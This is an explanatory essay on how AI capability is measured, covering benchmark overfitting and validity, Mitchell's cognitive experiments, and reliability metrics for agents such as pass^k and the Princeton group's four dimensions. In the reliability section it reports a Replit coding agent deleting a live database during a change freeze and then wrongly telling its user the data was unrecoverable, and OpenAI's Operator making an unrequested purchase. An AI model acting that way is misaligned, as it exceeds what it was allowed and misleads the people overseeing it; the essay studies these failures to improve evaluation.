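A developer can also raise a score without the model seeing the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a benchmark is widely used, researchers keep the techniques that do well on it and drop the others. After enough rounds, the remaining techniques suit that benchmark in particular.

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 80% of all possible questions of some kind correctly. It tests them on a benchmark of 200 questions and releases the one with the best score. That version would score about 85% by luck alone, but would get only about 80% of new questions right. In practice, versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, which would make this gap smaller, but companies also make many such choices over several years, which would make it larger.

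Something like this seems to have happened with GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. Models scored significantly lower when researchers tested them on newly written problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues think the likely cause is contamination, but years of choosing techniques that did well on GSM8K would produce a similar drop.

A benchmark score is weaker evidence of wider ability if the developer has worked hard on that benchmark. Similarly, if a school teaches only the topics that come up in the exam, its pupils' marks are a worse guide than other pupils' marks to how well they know the rest of the syllabus. Preparing for a kind of question isn't cheating, and a student who works through past papers may learn the subject that way.

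### A fixed set of questions taken to stand for all ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares the most influential benchmarks of the time to a museum in a 1974 children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover walks through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. The benchmarks included ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that many researchers treated as a test of general visual understanding, and GLUE, a group of language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding.

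Shared tests became common in AI in the 1980s, for practical jobs such as transcribing speech, where the test closely resembled the job. Raji and colleagues object to using such tests to measure something as vague as understanding. They argue that the makers of general benchmarks mostly chose tasks that were easy to obtain, when they should have started from a theory of the ability they wanted to measure. They dispute that a high score shows general ability, without denying that the benchmarks are useful.

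Pollsters can estimate the views of millions by questioning a thousand people because they know roughly who the millions are and try to choose people who represent them. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to draw a random sample, so people choose the questions themselves, and their choices can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

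*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly, and each should agree less closely with a knowledge benchmark. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities and 39 meant to measure aspects of safety. The capability benchmarks often agreed as closely with benchmarks of a different ability as with benchmarks of the same one.

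They found the same thing for individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first from a single ability score for the model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, using separate scores improved the predictions by an average of 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by only 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. So the distinction between reasoning and knowledge did not help explain the models' answers.

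In one comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, reading comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The formats were multiple choice, short answers with an exact solution, and free answers graded by another model.

People who believe that models have a general ability would expect reasoning and knowledge scores to rise and fall together if both depend on the general factor described in the previous section. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of such a factor. But if a reasoning benchmark ranks models in the same order as a knowledge benchmark, a company can't cite its model's score on the reasoning benchmark as evidence that the model is good at reasoning in particular.

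### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of benchmarks check construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and they used a language model to help screen out papers that did not introduce a relevant benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

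The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the official one. The table shows how many benchmarks met some of the standards the reviewers looked for.

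| Standard | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measured this | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

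Even when the makers gave a definition, the reviewers judged it to be contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

When two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends before the release of Humanity's Last Exam. But nearly half of the papers in the review, all of which had passed peer review at leading conferences, gave no evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

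A benchmark whose validity has not been checked may still be valid, but anyone who reads its score as a measure of reasoning, for example, is relying on the name of the test.

### Mitchell's proposal for testing machine cognition

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers need better experiments more than harder questions. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means. She wants researchers to study it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals, who also may not think like adult humans.

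Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles for researchers. They should watch for their tendency to see human qualities in other things, and look for other explanations of a success and run experiments to rule them out. They should vary the questions, investigate how the system reaches its answers, and distinguish a lack of ability from an obstacle that hides an ability. They should also study the errors and publish disappointing results.

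Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry concluded that the horse's abilities were real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed slightly.

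Psychologists are just as suspicious of claims about babies. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill over one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped, and found that infants chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first team disputed this, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI researchers need to do more of this kind of experimental testing of each other's claims.

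She and her colleagues have applied the approach to language models. In one experiment, she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then repeated the puzzles with a made-up alphabet in which some letters had changed places or become symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

Another experiment used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same rule to a new grid. Mitchell's group asked OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, which were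 irrelevant to the idea the puzzle was meant to test.

Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When the group showed the models pictures of the grids, the models sometimes gave the right rule but failed because they got the grid's size wrong. These models are all old now, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. But even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* did clearly worse when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

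### New problems and moving goalposts

The strongest reply to the contamination objection is that models solved open problems in 2026, including Navier–Stokes. The models could not have memorised proofs that did not yet exist, and it is implausible that shallow pattern-matching to exam questions produced them.

These results have made some of the sceptics' examples out of date. Mitchell quotes a warning by other researchers that success on olympiad problems would not show expert-level mathematical reasoning. That was a fair warning about olympiad scores, but few people would now deny that AI can reason about mathematics at an expert level. However, a proof of a famous conjecture does not show whether the same system can remember a client's instructions. A single proof also does not show how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve.

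The other common reply is that critics keep changing the standard. Musser recalls that the field used to redefine what separated people from machines after every advance, from chess programs to chatbots. If critics reject each test as soon as a machine passes it, their doubts may have little to do with the test.

Some changes of standard are justified. Good chess once seemed to require general intelligence, until programs that could do nothing else beat the best human players. This showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence, so it would have been foolish to keep using it as a test. It is fairer to accuse critics of changing their standards when they won't say what would satisfy them. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did so in their list of ten tasks. But Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark, and it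 is hard to see what test could prove him wrong.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a more definite standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person, learn better and need to read far less. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, similarly distinguishes having skills from acquiring them efficiently. Efficient learning is reasonable to want, but requiring it would exclude a system that could do every job a person can but had needed the whole internet to learn how.

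Companies have also changed their criteria for AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, although OpenAI's charter defines it by the work a system can do. Accusing critics of changing their criteria questions their consistency, but an exam is still only a sample of behaviour, however often critics have changed their minds about which exam to use.

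### How much the scores still tell us

Contamination remains a good reason to distrust a high score on an old, public test, but it can't explain the progress of AI as a whole. Training aimed at particular benchmarks is harder to rule out, because developers can prepare for a type of question even when the questions are secret. Such training probably inflates many scores, but it doesn't explain success on problems that nobody knew how to solve.

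The objection to treating a fixed set of questions as a measure of all ability is much harder to answer. Even a new, secret and extremely difficult mathematics exam tests only mathematics. Adding exams in other subjects broadens the sample, and correlations between benchmarks show that models that do well in one area tend to do well in others. But those correlations cover only tested abilities, so they can't show that a model also has the abilities the benchmarks leave out, which is the link the critics asked for.

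Exam scores are still informative. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to denying this in 2023, when they wrote that GPT-4's exam results "tell us very little" about how it would cope with the problems professionals face. But different capability benchmarks rank models in similar orders, which would not happen if scores were mostly noise. The more defensible conclusion is that scores are informative about less than people claim. Bean and colleagues conclude something similar about GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid test of school mathematics but doubtful evidence about logical reasoning in general.

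Fletcher and Khan treat benchmark results as probably necessary but insufficient evidence of AGI. A low score is therefore more useful than a high one for judging whether a model is AGI. A model that keeps failing a fair test of some ordinary human ability probably isn't generally intelligent, unless it fails for an incidental reason, such as misreading the size of a grid. A model that passes may still lack an ability the test left out. The airline from the first section could reasonably use benchmark scores to choose three or four models to try, but it would still need to measure how often each one sends a refund to the wrong card.

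## The case for judging AI by its reliability on bounded tasks

The fullest argument for measuring reliability directly comes from a Princeton University group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the critics in the previous section. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a database. They accept that agents have become much more capable, but object that developers usually report one number, the average share of tasks an agent completes, when people deciding whether to use the agent need to know more.

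### From an average score to a decision about a job

People who deploy AI make decisions about particular jobs. An airline can decide whether an agent should handle refunds without deciding whether the agent is intelligent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on interviews with teams that run agents, found that these jobs can be too specific for any standard benchmark. One team gave each client its own tools and adapted the agent's dialogue to local usage. Most deployers (74%) relied on people to judge their agents' work.

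Testing an agent on its actual job can be slow and expensive. Teams in regulated industries had no public data, and some spent months collecting and labelling examples. Teams with AI agents for insurance work sometimes learned of a mistake only when it cost someone money. A benchmark score is much cheaper to get, so testing reliability on the actual job is worth the extra expense only if the score leaves out something important.

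An average success rate leaves out how much harm failures do and whether they are predictable, as with the two agents in the first section that had the same success rate but failed in different ways. Suppose two refund agents each handle 10,000 requests a month and get the same score of 99%. The first agent's 100 mistakes are all simple cases passed to staff, which cost the airline $5 each, or $500 a month. The second agent sends 100 refunds to the wrong card, which could cost $30,000 a month if those refunds average $300.

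### Certifying equipment for stated conditions

Engineers in older industries usually define reliability as the probability that a system will do its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They don't rely on average performance. Before an aircraft instrument goes into service, for example, they test whether it can withstand extreme temperatures, vibration, lightning and electromagnetic interference.

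In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this way of thinking to AI. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. If a company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, it has to repeat the tests that the change could affect, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

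Rabanser and colleagues concede that the engineers' definition does not yet fit AI agents. It is unclear whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance all the web pages and requests an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing.

These problems are much smaller for a bounded task. The airline's rules define a failure, limit what the agent may do and set when it may operate. Customers can still type anything, so the airline can't describe the agent's inputs as fully as an aircraft maker can describe a range of temperatures. The airline can use the engineers' method but should be less confident in the results.

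### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues studied practices in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries where failures can kill, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In a companion essay, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare these concerns to what we expect of a reliable coworker.

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it does the same task under the same conditions. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown. If a refund agent receives the same request five times and approves it three times, it is inconsistent, and two customers with identical bookings could get different answers.

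Robustness means that an agent keeps working when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. Carmakers test their vehicles with failed sensors and in bad weather. For a flight-booking agent, the change may be as small as a customer's wording. The agent is not robust if it books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM".

A system is predictable if people can tell when it is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers, for example, model thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong. An AI agent can warn its users by reporting low confidence, but only if its stated confidence is accurate. Suppose a software team lets an agent block any code change that the agent is at least 85% confident contains a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it will block many changes that have no bugs.

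Safety here means only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results. It does not cover deliberate attacks or whether the agent has good goals. Aviation certification rules require the worst failures to be the rarest. Two file-management agents might both complete 80% of their tasks, but one misnames folders when it fails while the other permanently deletes documents.

Rabanser and colleagues cite a severe failure from July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he managed to do so. Replit responded partly by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage an agent can do even if it makes as many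 mistakes as before.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of four dimensions is partly a matter of judgement. Pan and colleagues add recoverability (how well a system recovers from failure) and governability (how well people can control it).

The Princeton group measures its four dimensions with twelve metrics and averages three of them into an overall score. It leaves safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. But averaging the other three dimensions has a similar drawback, since good consistency can offset poor predictability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures but reports each one separately, which fits the Princeton argument better than an overall score does.

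### When consistency is unwelcome

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would be nearly useless, as would a writing assistant that always told the same story. Even in ordinary work, an agent that can try different approaches may handle an unexpected obstacle better than one that always follows the same plan.

Rabanser and colleagues answer that people should choose the dimensions to suit the job. A team that uses an agent to test and release software may want identical results from identical inputs. A team that wants fresh ideas can give consistency less weight or ignore it, and can often raise the model's temperature setting to make its output more varied.

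This is a good answer, although it makes reliability scores harder to compare across jobs. It would also let a company drop any dimension its agent did badly on, so the company should choose the dimensions before running the tests.

The objection is also limited mainly to the group's measures of consistency that compare the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. The group's main measure depends only on whether each attempt succeeds. If success means producing ten usable ideas, a tool that produces ten different usable ideas every time is perfectly consistent by that measure. Most people who want varied ideas still want a tool that dependably produces good ones.

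### Eggs and air fares

Rabanser and colleagues cite several public incidents to show that agents can seem capable and still fail in use. One involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Fowler explains that he had given Operator his logins for grocery services, which gave it access to his saved credit cards.

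Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to another site. While Fowler was away from his computer, it bought a dozen there for $13.19, or about $31 with fees and a tip. He had not asked it to buy anything, and OpenAI said Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company told him it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Someone who tested Operator with one or two purchases could easily have missed a problem that occurs only occasionally.

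The other incident is closer to the refund example. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's policy ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused him a partial refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

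The Air Canada case is weak evidence about modern AI agents. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, so we don't know whether the chatbot had done well on any test. But the case does show the value of testing an AI on the job it will do, because anyone with a copy of the policy could have caught the mistake by asking the chatbot the same question.

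Neither incident shows how often agents fail. Pan and colleagues point out that stories about failures can help engineers identify causes, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often people used the system.

### More autonomy requires more reliability

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews what it does, but it would be unacceptable if it worked on its own.

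Suppose an AI agent prepares refunds for an airline and gets one in ten wrong. A clerk takes ten minutes to process a refund by hand and two minutes to check one the agent has prepared. If the clerk catches every mistake and redoes those refunds, each refund takes an average of three minutes, two for checking and one for redoing, which saves 70% of the clerk's time. If checking took nine minutes, the agent would save no time. Without the clerk, one customer in ten would get the wrong outcome.

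This calculation assumes that the clerk never misses a mistake, but people often trust automated systems too much. A clerk who caught nine mistakes in ten would still let one wrong refund through in every hundred requests. Supervision can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it, as it did when Fowler walked away from his computer.

The need for supervision might help explain why AI agents have changed the economy only gradually despite their high benchmark scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this in their essay, though they call their findings tentative and say that unreliability is not the only cause. The hypothesis is plausible, because companies that can use agents only where somebody checks the work will save less and have less reason to reorganise around them. Anthropic surveyed more than 80,000 people about AI, and unreliability was the concern they raised most often.

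Coding assistants fit the hypothesis, since they spread widely while still making many mistakes, and programmers usually review their output. But programmers can also test code automatically, which is much harder to do with, say, insurance decisions.

Slow economic change has other explanations too. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. To find out how much unreliability matters, researchers would need to compare the adoption of agents that differ in reliability but are otherwise similar.

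### Claims that a test can refute

Another argument for judging AI on bounded tasks is that claims about them are easier to prove wrong. If a supplier tells an airline that its agent handles 99% of refund requests correctly under the airline's rules, the airline can test it on 1,000 typical requests. The airline should expect about ten failures if the claim is true, and can safely reject the claim if it sees 40.

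*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests of reliability on bounded tasks work well for systems built to do one task. Evaluators know what to measure, can define the inputs, and can repeat one another's tests. General-purpose models lack these advantages because they have no single task to measure against.

Giving a general-purpose model a bounded task restores much, but not all, of what is missing. Wang and colleagues warn that different instructions or further training can change how a model behaves even when the task seems the same. The airline therefore has to test the agent it will use, with its instructions and tools.

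Claims of general intelligence are often much harder to disprove. AI Snake Oil divides definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a problem with each. The first kind depends on AI's effects on the world, such as whether it outperforms people at most valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "category error" to test for this in a laboratory, because the answer depends partly on what society allows AI to do. An AI system can't do the whole job of a medical researcher, for instance, if nobody lets it run experiments on people. The second kind requires humanlike understanding, which is difficult to observe. The third relies on benchmarks, which developers can learn to beat without making their systems more useful.

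Different definitions can also lead to different conclusions about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Three did not, and the fifth, based on economic effects, was inconclusive without evidence that AI had replaced human labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results might differ for newer systems. Still, someone defending a claim of AGI can often find a definition that supports it.

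*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AGI is unachievable if it means being able to do anything a computer could in principle do, and isn't truly general if it means being able to do some chosen set of tasks. This standard of generality is too strict if, as Chen and colleagues argue, general intelligence doesn't require universal mastery.

A claim of general intelligence can also be precise enough to test. For example, a claim that GPT-5 was AGI would have been false under the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. A vague claim about a job, such as "Our agent reliably handles customer service", is almost impossible to refute until the supplier says which requests the claim covers, what counts as a correct outcome, and how many failures would prove it wrong.

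## How reliability on a task is measured

To check a supplier's claims about a refund agent, an airline has to run the agent on realistic requests and grade what it does. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents this way, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In each task, a language model plays a customer, following a private instruction. In one, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do either the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent sees her messages and a policy document, and has tools for reading and changing the shop's database.

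When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The simulated customer words things differently each time, so repeating a task tests whether the agent can handle different wordings of the same request.

An agent can pass without following the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids, and still leave the database in the correct state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 tasks in which the grader also checks for unauthorised changes. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting to 11am should not also send new invitations to the outside guests.

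The airline also has to decide how to score a referral to staff. Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that it can't support a conclusion and hands the case to a person. That seems right, but an agent that referred every customer would then get a perfect score, so the airline should also record how many requests the agent completes itself.

### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

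Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to evaluate agents in jobs such as customer service.

To estimate either one, a tester runs a task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. For that task,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

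C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The number of attempts of interest, *k*, can't exceed *n*. The tester then averages the results over all the tasks.

Suppose a refund agent handles the same request five times and gets it right three times. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs. Both runs succeed in three of those pairs, and both fail in one. So pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%, and pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

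Counting pairs of runs gives an estimate that is correct on average. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% gives 36%, but this method's estimates are too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

The two measures can differ widely. GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench tests, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

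### Two agents that both score 90%

Two hypothetical agents each score 90% on a test of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

Repeating a task doesn't change A's result, because A either always solves a given task or never does. B is almost certain to solve any task at least once in eight attempts, since its chance of failing all eight is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. But its chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

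A is usually easier to deploy. If its failures follow a pattern, like the shared bookings in the first section, the airline can send those requests to staff. Even if there is no obvious pattern, a developer can reproduce each failure, look for the cause and check that a fix has worked. B's failures are harder to reproduce because a request it got wrong will probably succeed when the developer tries it again.

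The airline gets this advantage only if it can tell which requests A will fail. Otherwise, A's consistency doesn't help when the requests come in, because both agents will get about 1,000 of 10,000 similar requests wrong. The chance that eight different customers in a row all get the right outcome is about 43% with either agent. When two agents have the same average, a higher pass^8 means that the mistakes fall more consistently on the same tasks, not that there are fewer of them.

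B is the better choice when its results are easy to check, as with a proof or a piece of code. The airline could also have B decide each refund three times and follow the majority. If B's mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 97% of the time. Repeating the decision would not help with A, because it would make the same mistake each time.

### The Princeton metrics

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics that also cover how the agent behaves. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They applied the metrics to airline tasks from τ-bench and to GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files.

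| Group | Metric | What the tester looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by mix | The proportions of different actions in each run |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | The order of the actions in each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
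| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded requests, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | The match between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher after successes than after failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The gap between confidence and result on each task |
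| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when all runs succeed or all fail and 0 when half succeed. The agent's score is the average outcome consistency over all tasks.

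For agent A, *p* is 1 on 90 tasks and 0 on the other ten. Both values give a consistency of 1, so A's score is 1. For agent B, *p* is 0.9 on every task, and its score is (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent that failed every task would score 1, the same as A. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure variation separately from accuracy, but it means nobody should read the consistency score on its own.

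Running each task only five times also makes an unreliable agent look more consistent than it is. B would succeed in all five runs on about 59% of tasks and appear perfectly consistent on them. Its measured score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

The two trajectory metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs of the same task. Suppose a refund agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules, issues the refund and writes to the customer. In another run, it reads the rules before looking up the booking. The first metric compares the mix of actions, which is identical in both runs, so the score is 1. The second counts the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here, two changes are needed in a sequence of four actions, so the score is 0.5.

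That difference is harmless, but an auditor would object if the agent sometimes checked the rules only after paying the refund. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to differences near the end of a run, on the grounds that some exploration at the start is normal while uncertainty at the end is a sign of trouble. For refunds, the airline might do better to list the unacceptable sequences of steps and count how often they occur.

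Resource consistency matters mostly for budgets. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses 3 tool calls for a request on one run and 47 for the same request on another. They divide the standard deviation of each resource's use by its average, take the mean of these ratios, and convert it to a score that falls as the variation grows. An agent whose resource use typically varies by half its average would score about 0.61.

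### Robustness

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9.

For the prompt metric, GPT-4o rewrites each request five times as a hurried person would, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. For the environment metric, the testers change how the data looks without changing its meaning, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" and a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber".

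For the fault metric, the test software interferes with 20% of the agent's tool calls, imitating timeouts, server errors and lost connections. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about one call in fifty would end in a lasting failure. This may be part of the reason most models score near the maximum.

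Measuring robustness as a ratio of average accuracies can also miss real changes. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and its robustness is a perfect 1, even though a customer who reworded a request could get a different answer.

Raj and colleagues detect such changes by running the original request and the altered request several times each, then measuring how similar the agent's actions are from run to run. If the alteration makes no difference, a run of the original request and a run of the altered one should be about as similar as two runs of the same request. This comparison separates the effect of rewording from the variation that an inconsistent agent shows anyway.

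### Stated confidence

After each task, the testers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They use this method because most customers of AI companies can't inspect a model's internal workings. The method tests whether an agent can recognise a failure afterwards, which is useful for deciding what staff should review, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have predicted the failure before starting.

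To measure calibration, the testers group tasks by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. They average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success.

Agent B is right 90% of the time, so if it says "90%" after every task, its calibration is perfect. But because the number is always the same, it is useless for choosing which refunds to review. Another agent could say "60%" after every success and "50%" after every failure. Its percentages would be wrong, but the airline could still catch every mistake by sending the 50% cases to staff.

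The Brier score combines the two qualities. For each task, the tester counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then squares the difference between this result and the agent's confidence. The score is 1 minus the average of these squares. An agent that gave 100% confidence on every task it completed and 0% on every task it failed would score 1. B, which says "90%" every time, would score 0.91.

An agent that is right half the time and always gives 50% as its confidence is as well calibrated as B and as bad at telling its successes from its failures, but its Brier score is only 0.75. The Brier score therefore rises with accuracy, even though Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Because their overall reliability score uses the Brier score alone to represent predictability, an agent can raise its reliability score partly by becoming more accurate.

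### Broken rules

For the safety metrics, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for violations. On the airline tasks it checks, among other things, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, charged or refunded the right amount, and resisted pressure to bend the rules. An agent can solve a task and still break a rule. For example, it might skip the identity check because the caller gave a booking number. That caller may well be the right person, but the next one might be a thief who guessed the number.

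Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with a violation, the testers give the worst one a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Harm severity is 1 minus the average of these weights. To get the combined safety score, the testers multiply the probability of a violation by the average weight and subtract the result from 1.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average and treat any decline in safety as a reason for concern, whatever the other scores are. To see why, suppose an agent scores 0.90 on each of consistency, robustness and predictability, but destroys a customer's records in one task out of every hundred. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.90 to about 0.92.

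The separate score has a similar weakness, because an agent that commits four minor violations in a hundred tasks gets 0.99, the same as the one that destroys records. The airline should look directly at the number of severe violations.

### Errors in the answer key

All of these measures depend on official answers, and some official answers are wrong. This does little damage while agents fail often, but it can make a test useless for judging a very good agent. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong, so that an agent fails those tasks even when it does them correctly. If agents are as good at those tasks as at the others, the results look like this:

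| True success rate | Recorded success rate | Share of recorded failures that were really successes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94% | 83% |

Errors in the test barely matter when an agent's true success rate is 60%, but at 99% they account for five in six recorded failures. A supplier could therefore never use the test to show that its agent is right 99% of the time.

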